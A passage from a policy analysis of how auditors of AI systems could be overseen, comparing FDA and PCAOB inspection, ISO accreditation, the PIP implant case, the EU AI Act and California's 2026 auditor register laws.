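Drug regulators also have clearer endpoints. A bioequivalence study has a numerical limit, while an auditor deciding whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers has no such limit. The contrast is smaller for new drugs. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment, mainly because it reduced a protein in the brain, although none of the agency's outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed it helped patients. Experts can disagree about what an honest study proves, and a regulator should not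 disqualify a tester for reaching an unpopular conclusion. The FDA's grounds for disqualification are mostly about broken rules and false information, and it would be good to limit the grounds for disqualifying AI auditors in the same way.

A medicine also changes much less than an AI system. Each new batch should contain the same substance as the tablets in the trial, and a manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for major changes to how it makes the drug. A developer may alter a model many times after an audit. Some medical devices now contain AI, and the FDA lets their makers seek advance approval for a plan that describes future changes and how they will test them. An audit could similarly state which changes it covers and which would require a new audit. That would work better for planned updates than for abilities that nobody expected.

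A drug's trials concern a particular disease and dose, even though doctors can legally prescribe it for conditions the FDA has not considered. By contrast, one customer may use a general-purpose model to write code while another uses it to get medical advice. This difference supports the AI Now Institute's view that FDA methods suit particular uses best. It also means rejecting an auditor's work would be simplest for something like a hiring tool, where the law can specify exactly what the audit is for.

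Tests of AI models can be quicker to repeat than animal studies. Replacing one of IBT's two-year rat studies took at least another two years, whereas a second auditor might rerun a set of questions on an AI model in days. To make this possible, the developer would need to keep the version tested, and the first auditor would need to record the questions and settings. An oversight body could require both. Interviews with staff and inspections of a company's security would take longer to repeat, and the company might have changed in the meantime.

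The FDA's own reviewers may be the hardest part of the agency to copy. They receive data from many companies and can notice patterns that no single client would see, as happened with Synapse. Inspectors can also find clues in a laboratory's records. MedTech Dive reports that inspectors at one of the two Chinese laboratories noticed that many animals were recorded as gaining exactly half a gram, which the laboratory's own study directors agreed was impossible.

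An oversight body for AI auditors could look for similar signs if auditors had to send it their detailed test results. It might find that two reports on different companies' systems contained the same long answers word for word, and ask to see the original records. It would need staff who understood the tests well enough to tell copied results from coincidence. With few experts of its own, it would have to trust the auditors' summaries, which could be misleading even if they looked scientific, as IBT's were. The FDA pays for much of its reviewing with fees from the companies whose products it reviews, which raises questions about its independence. In Europe, private certifiers, not a public agency, approve many medical devices.

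## Is accreditation enough without a regulator?

Private certifiers check many of the products sold in Europe, and accreditation is the usual way to check the certifiers. Governments could extend it to AI auditors fairly cheaply, because the accreditors and some of the standards already exist.

### How accreditors check certifiers

National accreditors, such as UKAS in Britain, assess certifiers of management systems against ISO/IEC 17021-1, an international standard for how certifiers should choose staff, plan audits, stay impartial and decide who passes. When a certifier applies for accreditation, the accreditor's assessors read its procedures and files and watch its auditors examine a client. If the work meets the standard, the accreditor publishes the certifier's name and the kinds of certificate the accreditation covers.

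The assessors usually come back once a year and repeat the full assessment every few years. A certifier that does not correct the faults they find can lose its accreditation, temporarily or permanently. Accreditors also review one another under international agreements, which help British certificates be accepted abroad.

These visits resemble the PCAOB's inspections, but the penalties are much weaker. An accreditor can't normally fine a certifier, and a certifier that loses its accreditation can go on selling certificates unless customers or the law require accredited ones. California's new law doesn't require accreditation and treats it as information for an auditor to disclose.

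Certifiers also pay the accreditors that assess them, so accreditors have the same conflict of interest as auditors. EU law limits this problem by allowing each country only one national accreditor, which must not seek a profit, so a certifier can't easily switch to a more lenient one. Britain has the same arrangement, but in the United States several private accreditors compete for certifiers' business.

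### What a certificate for AI management covers

In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which adds to the general standard for certifiers. It applies to those that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. The British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), explains that the standard includes specific criteria for staff competence because the market is new.

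The standard, ISO/IEC (2025), has rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest, the technical knowledge their auditors must demonstrate, and their use of outside experts. It also covers what happens after a company passes, including surveillance visits, complaints, and the suspension or withdrawal of a certificate.

A binding annex covers how long an audit should take. This could be important because auditors in Gujarat probably skipped measurements when the usual fee did not cover the work. If every accredited certifier has to follow the same rules on audit length, none can win clients by offering a much shorter visit.

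An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI and gives little information about how any model behaves. If a company's chatbot answers questions about medicines, a certifier can check that the company has assessed the risks, put someone in charge of dangerous answers and kept records of complaints. But the standard sets no minimum share of answers that must be correct. If the company finds 50 dangerous answers, records them and follows its own procedure for accepting the risk, it might keep its certificate, even though an uncertified rival's chatbot could be safer.

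The certificate is still useful, because outside assessors have rarely looked at how the leading developers govern themselves. But a customer who wants to know whether the chatbot is safe also needs someone to test it. BSI already sells a separate service that examines algorithms, models and datasets.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The history of European medical devices shows what can happen when a certifier concentrates on a company's procedures. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). To sell the implants in Europe, PIP needed a certificate from a notified body of its choice rather than approval from a government agency. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company.

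According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had to audit PIP's quality system, examine the file describing the implant's design, and inspect the company periodically. The law also allowed it to arrive unannounced and ask for tests, but did not generally require either. Between 1998 and 2008, it visited PIP eight times and announced every visit. It never ordered an inspection of the implants themselves.

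From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a cheaper, unapproved silicone gel instead of the Nusil gel named in its file. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records, and employees hid the gel when they knew an audit was coming. But PIP did not falsify its records of Nusil purchases, which showed that it bought no Nusil gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants.

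An auditor who compared the two figures would have known that something was wrong. The French judges concluded that a surprise visit would then have uncovered the other gel, as would asking Nusil's maker how much it had delivered. Instead, the fraud lasted until March 2010, when inspectors from the French health products agency found it during a two-day visit. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. A court later convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

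An AI auditor could make the same kind of comparison. Suppose a bank says its staff spend ten minutes reviewing each of the 20,000 loan applications its software rejects every month. That would take more than 3,300 hours, but if the bank has five reviewers who each work 160 hours a month, they have only 800. The reviews can't be happening as described, and an auditor who read only the bank's written policy would miss this.

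In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland defends itself by saying that PIP's sophisticated fraud deceived health authorities as well as the certifier, and that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. In court, it argued that comparing gel purchases with production was complicated, and that the law required such a check only if there were already signs of trouble. It added that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009.

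TÜV Rheinland's strongest argument is that it could not react to signs of trouble it had not seen. But the French judges found that its auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department on visits between 2004 and 2009. The records the auditors said they had examined showed no gel purchases at all, which was an obvious anomaly. German judges worked from a different account, in which TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records.

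### What the courts decided

A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision two years later. In Germany, a patient named Elisabeth Schmitt claimed €40,000 and lost in two courts. The second court said that the certifier's work was not meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, disagreed with part of this. Its press summary, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), says that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who use the devices. A notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but it must act when evidence suggests that a device may break the rules. The court left each country to decide when a careless notified body must pay compensation.

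The German Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) still rejected Schmitt's appeal in *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017). But in *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* (2020), it accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body, because the law on certifying devices was partly meant to protect them.

French patients did better, though slowly. In 2018, France's highest civil court quashed the 2015 appeal ruling and sent the case to the Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In February 2021, in another PIP case, the court in Aix-en-Provence became the first French appeal court to hold TÜV Rheinland liable, according to justice.fr (2021). The Paris court followed in May with a decision that entitled about 2,700 women to compensation, according to DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021).

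In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding that TÜV Rheinland had been careless. But it quashed the order to pay compensation, because the Aix judges had held the company liable for implants certified from April 2001, before the fraud began. The same judges had found that the auditors should have noticed the problem in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent that part of the case to Lyon, and on the same day it overturned all or part of several related judgments. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that two more rulings in 2024 confirmed that the certifier could be liable.

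More than 13 years after the fraud came to light, French courts were therefore still deciding how much of the harm TÜV Rheinland had to pay for. Such lawsuits may eventually compensate patients and make other certifiers more careful, but they came too late to protect the women who received implants after 2004. An overseer who reread the 2004 audit file and checked a few of PIP's purchases would have had a good chance of stopping the fraud early.

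The PIP case also shows that official approval of a certifier is not enough. Germany had designated TÜV Rheinland under European law, which went beyond voluntary accreditation. Regulators can miss things too, and the French agency took more than seven years to find the gel. But the agency had the power to go in and inspect the product, and it eventually used that power.

### Tighter rules and a backlog

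The EU first responded in 2013, when the European Commission had its own experts and those of other countries join national authorities in assessing notified bodies. It also recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. In 2017, the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation, which requires a surprise audit at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, checks of the materials must include, where appropriate, comparing the amounts bought with the number of devices made, which would have exposed PIP.

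As oversight tightened, the number of notified bodies, which certify medical devices, fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2018. Some of those that left had probably done poor work, but others merged or decided the business was no longer worth the cost. Those that remained had to apply again for designation under the new regulation, and only 36 had it by the end of 2022.

A backlog followed. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications for certificates under the new rules, and notified bodies had issued 1,990, according to Commission figures. Nearly 23,000 certificates under the old rules were still valid, and most would have expired by May 2024. The EU avoided a mass withdrawal of devices by extending the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

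The delays may have caused deaths. Gandjour (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*, modelled the effects in Germany. In the study's main scenario, safer devices prevent between 225 and 1,875 deaths a year, while manufacturers' decisions to withdraw devices cause between 163 and 1,884. Delays in certification also cause 700 to 4,200 deaths in total.

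The two yearly ranges are almost the same, so we can't tell from the model whether the regulation saves lives overall. The model also assumes, rather than measures, that the new rules prevent three-quarters of deaths caused by devices. The number of those deaths is uncertain too, since official German reports recorded only about 17 a year, while Gandjour puts the true figure between 300 and 2,500.

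There is better evidence that the old system let through riskier products. Gandjour cites a finding by Hwang and colleagues that devices approved first in the EU were 2.9 times as likely to face a later safety alert or recall as those approved first in the United States. The devices may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. For AI, it would be sensible to tighten the rules for auditors before thousands of companies depend on their certificates, and to allow time for enough auditors to qualify.

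### Who needs a notified body under the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act copies much of the regulatory system in device law, but it requires outside certification for only some of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties, and Cooley, a law firm, lists the new start dates.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The maker, if it fully applies recognised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
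| Systems for hiring, education, credit and similar uses | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or toy | Whoever the law on that product requires, which may be a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment also moved machinery out of most of these rules, leaving it to separate machinery law.

The EU is surprisingly lenient with hiring tools. It lets the maker assess its own product, whereas New York makes employers get an independent bias audit. The EU's assessment is broader, covering matters such as data quality and human oversight as well as bias, and public authorities can investigate the system later. Self-assessment also avoids a queue of companies waiting for a small number of certifiers, but it means that nobody outside the company has to check the system before it goes on sale.

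In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) argued that a draft of the Act should give researchers and campaigners access to data and models, as the Digital Services Act does for data from large online platforms. Their examples of outside scrutiny include the exposure of discrimination in an algorithm that Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. Outsiders can look for harms that the rules overlook, while certification aims to establish that a company follows the rules. Better accreditation of paid auditors would not give these outsiders any access.

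The Act goes further than ordinary accreditation where it requires a notified body. A national authority designates the body, monitors it, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The Commission can investigate when it doubts a body's competence. The body must be independent of the companies it assesses, though they still choose and pay it.

Designation has been slow. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming the responsible authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries had still not appointed the authorities that would approve certifiers of medical devices containing AI. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), cites late technical standards and late national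 certification arrangements as reasons for the delay. The extra time lowers the risk of another backlog if the authorities use it to designate enough certifiers.

### Britain starts with individuals

Britain has chosen to improve the AI auditing profession before regulating it. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government favoured recognising qualified individuals over certifying auditors' methods or accrediting whole firms.

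Officials were cautious about certifying methods, such as a firm's test for bias, partly because certifying cybersecurity products had been slow and expensive. Certification under an international scheme called the Common Criteria took six months to a year on average, and the cost put many firms off. AI auditors also combine different methods for different clients, and a certificate might discourage them from updating a method as knowledge improved. People might also take a certificate to mean that experts agreed on a method when they did not. Certifying a harmful measure would help to spread it, and the roadmap cites a warning from the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm.

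Officials thought it would be hard to write general accreditation requirements for firms in the market because they offer so many kinds of service. There were also few standards for accredited firms to certify against. Accredited certification of a firm's management seemed more practical, but it would mainly show that the firm was well organised.

The remaining option was to certify or register individual professionals, which the government thought could help clients recognise competent auditors and give newcomers a clearer route into the work. It saw the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards for cyber security professionals, as a possible model. Auditors might be certified or registered first, because auditing is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance. The main difficulty is a shortage of suitable courses, and research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly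 train their auditors themselves.

An auditor's loss of registration would still apply at a new company, as the FDA's bans on individuals do. But a well-qualified auditor may still work for a firm that wants to keep a reputation for leniency. The roadmap does little about the pressure to be lenient, and its code of ethics is voluntary, so a careless auditor could decline to sign it.

By June 2026, the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute were leading the consortium's work on measurement and innovation, according to techUK. The government had promised an £11 million fund for new ways to test AI, with applications due to open that spring. A scheme to certify or register auditors is to come only after the consortium finishes its code and skills framework.

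Customers could meanwhile put some pressure on auditors to get voluntary credentials. techUK reports that investors are asking for evidence of AI assurance, and that insurers are considering it when they decide what to cover. If an insurer refused reports from unaccredited auditors, the auditors affected would have a strong reason to get accredited. But insurers mainly want to avoid paying claims, so they have little reason to worry about a rejected job applicant who is unlikely to sue.

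### Could competing credentials lower standards?

Several organisations already sell qualifications to people who want to audit or govern AI. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) cites programmes from the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the International Algorithmic Auditors Association, and warns that competition could lead such organisations to offer cheaper, quicker and lower-quality training.

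Organisations that certify AI auditors could plausibly lower their standards to attract candidates, because they earn money from each one, and a candidate who mainly wants a line on a CV will prefer an easy course. Employers could discourage this by ignoring weak courses, but only if they can tell which ones are weak. In 2025, British officials found it difficult to judge the quality of existing certifications in AI assurance, and noted that no organisation accredited by UKAS issued any of them.

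However, Faveri and colleagues predicted a fall in standards without showing that one had occurred. Competition can also help, because rival courses may reach more people, keep prices down and adapt faster to new kinds of AI, all of which matter when auditors are scarce. A single compulsory qualification might suit the large firms that helped write it and keep out researchers with unusual backgrounds.

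They propose a legal minimum for training and credentials. They suggest that, at the least, lawmakers could require companies to complete assessments without specifying what the assessments must contain. That would leave auditors free to choose their methods, but it would do little to stop a race to the bottom, because companies could comply by buying the cheapest assessment. For example, TÜV Rheinland had to inspect PIP, but it was not legally required to check the quantity of gel.

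A stronger minimum standard would specify what an auditor has to know and require someone to check that the exams test it. Accreditors can do this under ISO/IEC 17024, an existing international standard for organisations that certify people. Accredited courses could then compete on price and teaching without competing to have the easiest exam. But candidates could still choose an unaccredited course unless a law required accreditation or enough employers refused to recognise courses without it.

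## What does California's register of AI auditors do?

From 1 January 2029, anyone who audits a company's AI controls for compliance with California law will have to register with the state, whatever their credentials. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which sets up the register, on 9 September 2026. He also signed SB 813, which requires the state to prepare to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

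Auditors will have to register, but they won't have to show that they are competent to do so. They will have to undergo an assessment to be designated as an IVO, but they can work without that designation, and no company has to hire an IVO.

### Which audits need a registered auditor?

As enacted, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. For example, California requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. AB 1405 covers an audit of that procedure but not a test of how well the chatbot plays chess.

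An unregistered person may not conduct, sell or offer a covered audit, but neither law requires any company to have one. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 1 July, noted that California had not yet enacted such a requirement despite many attempts. Two bills then before the Legislature proposed yearly audits of companion chatbots. Where no law requires an audit, the register will cover only audits that companies choose to buy.

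StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that a law signed in Illinois in July requires major developers of advanced AI to have an independent audit every year. The Illinois rules for these developers largely copy California's, apart from the audit. A firm that checks the same controls for both states would therefore need to register in California.

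More California audits may follow. Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies. Each new duty on AI companies would extend the register's reach, because a covered audit is one that checks compliance with state law.

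The wording might also cover people whom lawmakers probably did not mean to regulate. The ban applies to any "person", while the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. A company's own compliance staff probably don't have to register, nor does a journalist investigating whether a chatbot company follows its suicide procedure, because the rest of the law concerns auditors with clients. Outsiders who study only a system's results, as ProPublica did with court risk scores, seem even less likely to have to register. The state can issue regulations under the law, and it would be sensible to clarify who must register before 2029.

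### What auditors must file and report

California's Government Operations Agency will run the register. To join, an auditor pays a yearly fee and gives its business name, contact details, any certifications it holds and the California laws under which it conducts audits. It also describes its services in up to 500 words and files a standard operating procedure, which must cite any standards the auditor applies and give the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate or reliable. The auditor may black out trade secrets.

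The agency will publish this information with a registration number, which the auditor must display in its advertisements. The agency must also publish a prominent statement that registration is not an endorsement by the state. Clients will need that warning because an official number can look like a mark of quality. An auditor can register without any certifications. The law requires the people on an audit team to have the necessary skills between them, but nobody tests them before they start work.

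Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Such standards are not available for much of AI auditing, so this duty will be weak at first. The agency may adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence, and could make the register more demanding over time.

Each audit report must describe the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them. It must suggest ways to correct each fault where appropriate. It must also cover whether the client followed its own safety standards, as far as these are within the audit's scope. The auditor then signs and dates a statement that the audit met the law's requirements.

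The most useful rule may turn out to be that the report must disclose anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any serious gaps in the evidence or access. If a developer lets an auditor question a model but withholds security records, the report must disclose this when the records matter to the audit. The rule makes audit washing harder, at least when readers see the full report. Desai, who runs an auditing firm, asked for a similar disclosure in audits under the White House accord.

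Few people may see the auditor's report, however, because the auditor gives it to the client and does not have to publish it or send it to the state. The client has no duty under this law to fix the faults. The auditor must keep the report and the supporting documents for at least 10 years, so an investigator could later check what the auditor did.

### Independence from the client

The client still chooses and pays the auditor. The law allows reasonable payment for an audit but forbids other financial, business or employment ties that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement. An auditor also cannot audit its own work, so a consultancy that designed a chatbot's suicide-prevention procedure could not later audit it.

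Someone who worked for the client in the past 12 months cannot join the audit if their job included a major role in the matter being audited. A former member of the chatbot's safety team would have to wait, but a former member of the sales team probably would not. People working on an audit may not look for or accept a job with the client until their work on the audit ends.

These rules deal with the more obvious conflicts of interest. Unlike the reforms in Gujarat and Italy, they do not address an auditor's incentive to be lenient in order to be hired again next year. The law does not assign auditors at random, fix their fees or limit how long they may serve the same client.

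### What changed before the bill passed

Lawmakers rewrote AB 1405 substantially between 2025 and its passage in 2026.

| | 2025 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Audits covered | Those that a state law requires | Those that check controls needed to comply with state law |
| Taking a job with the client | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned only during the audit |
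| False statements in a report | Express ban on knowing misrepresentation | No express ban, but a signed statement of compliance |
| Auditor's filed procedure | Detailed enough for an outsider to judge it | References to standards and a description of the basis for claims |
| Client's confidential information | Auditor may disclose it only in listed cases | No specific rule |
| State's response to complaints | Keep them and share them with other agencies | May also investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case |
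| Licensed accountants | Same rules as other auditors | Mostly their own profession's rules |

The clearest loss is the 12-month bar on auditors joining a client. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) explained that the bar was meant to prevent collusion. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at an AI developer has a reason to please it, even if the two never discuss the job during the audit. Under the enacted law, the two can begin job talks as soon as the audit is over. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is stricter in some cases. It generally bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company whose finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

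The old ban also had problems. California rarely enforces agreements that stop people from changing jobs, so the 2025 version had to make an exception to that rule. The ban also applied to the "AI auditor", which could be a whole firm, so it was unclear what counted as taking a job. Limiting the ban to the people who led the audit would have avoided this second problem.

The enacted law also requires less detail in the procedure that auditors file, a change that has attracted less notice but could matter as much. The 2025 version would have let a client comparing two auditors read how each one worked, whereas under the enacted law both might list only the same international standard.

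The 2025 version, however, did not explicitly give the agency power to investigate auditors or remove them from the register. The final law is therefore stronger against an auditor someone has reported, though it requires less of auditors beforehand.

The register could be expensive for its size. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate for the 2025 version as $5 million to $10 million a year, which includes building the website, employing staff and handling complaints. Fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 200 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole estimate, each would pay $25,000 to $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but it might keep out a two-person consultancy. The Legislature could avoid the problem by paying part of the cost from general taxes.

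### Accountants answer mainly to their own board

Licensed accountants must register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their own profession's standards. These include the ethical code and audit standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

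The board complained in 2025 that the bill could lead to inconsistent audits and overlapping regulation. The exception addresses part of that complaint, and the board, unlike the agency, can take away an accountant's licence to practise. But the board's experience is mainly in financial work, so its investigators may not know whether 50 test conversations are enough to judge a chatbot.

The exception could cover much of the market, since large accounting firms carried out most of the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. It also means two firms could do equally careless audits and face different investigators. The wording does not make clear whether the agency could remove an accountant from the register without waiting for the board.

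### A false report in 2029

Suppose Ana Reyes, who is not an accountant, registers her five-person firm in January 2029. In March, a companion chatbot company hires her to check its procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. She writes in her report that her staff held 500 test conversations with the chatbot and that it responded properly in 490. They held only 50, and she made up the rest. She signs the statement that the audit complied with the law.

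The audit report goes to the client, and the state has no routine inspections that might uncover the missing tests. The agency's stated power to investigate begins when someone reports a violation to it.

Anyone can report Reyes through the agency's website, but hardly anyone would know about the fraud. The most likely person to report her is one of her own staff. She cannot legally punish an employee for reporting her, or use an employment contract to prevent it, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that she broke the law. If no employee comes forward, the fraud could stay hidden, as TRUSTe's alleged failures did for years. New York's reliance on complaints has worked badly too.

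If an employee does report her, the agency must keep the complaint for as long as she is registered and for 10 years afterwards. It may investigate, but it does not have to. If it does, it can obtain the information it reasonably needs, and it should quickly find out what she did, because she had to keep the documents behind her results and has none for 450 of the conversations.

The enacted law no longer expressly forbids a knowing misrepresentation in a report, but Reyes still broke the law by signing a false statement of compliance, failing to document her results and failing to exercise impartial judgement. The missing ban would matter more if an auditor kept complete records but described them misleadingly.

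Before removing Reyes from the register, the agency has to give her written notice of its reasons and a reasonable chance "to cure or contest" the removal. She might offer to run the other 450 tests, which would be a fair way to resolve an honest mistake but a poor response to invented evidence. The law leaves the procedure to the agency, which could decide that some violations cannot be cured.

If the agency removes an auditor from the register, she can no longer offer, sell or conduct covered audits. The law sets no minimum time before she can apply again. It also doesn't expressly stop her from working for another registered firm or starting a new one, whereas the FDA's debarment rules would impose such a ban on someone convicted of drug fraud. She can also keep selling AI tests that have nothing to do with California law.

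The agency can also refer her to the Attorney General. AB 1405 sets no fine, so the Attorney General would have to use another law, most likely California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted the false report as one violation, the penalty could be smaller than her fee. Prosecutors could seek more if she had deceived many clients.

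The law does not invalidate her earlier reports or require the agency to recheck them or warn the clients who bought them. The chatbot company could keep showing its report to investors. By contrast, if the FDA disqualifies a tester, the tester's clients may no longer be able to use its studies.

If Reyes had never registered, the state would have even fewer ways to act against her. The law bans unregistered auditing, but its provisions on investigation, removal and referral mention only registered auditors. The Attorney General could probably still sue her under the Unfair Competition Law.

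### How an auditor will become an IVO

By 1 January 2028, a year before the register has to open, the Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can apply to become IVOs, how it will judge them, and how it will suspend or end a designation. SB 813 does not require the agency to designate any IVOs by then. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework "voluntary".

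CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the enacted terms. An applicant must show its qualifications, name the tests and methods it plans to use, and supply documents the agency can use to check its claims. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess AI's risks, employs enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from its clients' control. An IVO may charge clients the market rate, but its pay may not depend on the result.

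The agency's procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation must take account of false statements in audit reports, poor records, conflicts of interest, failure to follow standards and lapses in cybersecurity. If Reyes were an IVO, she would therefore risk losing her designation as well as her place on the register. After its first year, an IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and any changes to its funding that affect its independence. It does not have to submit its audits, and the law does not provide for routine inspections.

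Before setting the criteria, the agency must hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the systems well, but their employers may later hire the IVOs.

The safety commission that some press reports attribute to SB 813 comes from an earlier draft. The bill began in 2025 as a proposal about how long occupational therapists should keep patients' records, before lawmakers replaced its entire contents. Under the first AI version, the Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models for safety. If a certified model injured someone, its developer could use the certificate as a defence in court. A later version reduced this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove.

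In 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member commission that would write two sets of standards, one for meeting the law's minimum requirements and a more demanding one for safety. The commission would also have set procedures for suspending both ordinary auditors and IVOs. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about uses of AI as different as medicine and transport. Lawmakers later dropped the commission and gave a smaller task to the Government Operations Agency, which must consider existing standards but does not have to write its own.

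The legal protection that the early drafts gave developers is also gone. A court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit does not decide the case. This helps injured people and gives developers less reason to shop for an easy certificate. But it also removes the main reason companies had to hire these bodies under the early drafts, so demand will now have to come from customers, insurers or later laws.

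### Too early or too weak?

Industry groups argued that California was moving too soon. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade association, opposed AB 1405 in a letter to the Senate because AI auditing lacked full standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the alliance also feared a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. Conflicting rules are a real risk, although SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept suitable audits done for other purposes.

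AB 1405 did not require any audits, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) explained. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies were therefore wrong to say that the bill would impose compulsory audits before enough qualified auditors existed. They made a better point in objecting that it lacked meaningful professional requirements. The enacted law added duties on competence and impartiality, but it still has no test for joining the register.

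Supporters replied that the field would not mature without some structure. TechEquity Action, a campaign group, pointed to automated systems for health insurance and unemployment benefits with error rates above 90%, which independent audits might have caught. Oakland Privacy, another campaign group, expected the register to help companies that had never bought an audit find a qualified auditor. The register will make auditors easier to find, but clients will have to judge their qualifications themselves.

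OpenAI supported both laws, though it preferred national requirements. Its support committed it to little, since neither law makes it hire an auditor, but it had also backed the Illinois law, which does require audits of large developers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the California laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". That is a fair description, because if California later makes audits compulsory, it will already know who offers them and will have a way to remove at least some bad auditors.

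Other states are considering related schemes. TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 813, cited a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut as signs of a growing patchwork of rules. Virginia's study of a similar scheme also dates from 2026. States that wait until after 2029 can see how many auditors register in California, what they pay, and whether anyone reports bad auditors.

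## How can anyone tell a good AI audit from a bad one?

California can remove an auditor for bad work only if someone can recognise that the work is bad. The auditor's conclusion is a poor guide, because a careless auditor can correctly approve a safe system and a careful one may miss a fault that nobody yet knows how to find. METR, for instance, thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk from its models but found the evidence inadequate. An oversight body therefore has to look at how the auditor worked. It can read the auditor's files, repeat some of the tests, give the auditor systems with planted flaws, or investigate after a system has caused harm.

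### Reading the auditor's files

PCAOB inspectors work mainly from files, and inspectors of AI auditors could start the same way. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work. They also recommend pre-registration, a practice from science, which would have auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results. An inspector can then check whether an auditor left out a test that went badly, or lowered the pass mark from 95% to 90% after the system scored 92%.

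An audit can be poor even if its file is complete. Suppose Ana Reyes, the imaginary auditor in the Californian example, had really held all 500 conversations with the chatbot but begun each one with an explicit statement of suicidal intent. Her file would be in order, but she would have learned little about how the chatbot responds to users who only hint at such thoughts. An inspector would have to know the subject well to see the problem.

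The file also depends on what the client recorded. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that AI developers often keep poor records of their data and tests, partly because they see record-keeping as slow and optional. If a developer didn't record which safety filters were on during an audit, an inspector can't tell whether the auditor tested the system that customers use.

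### Repeating the tests

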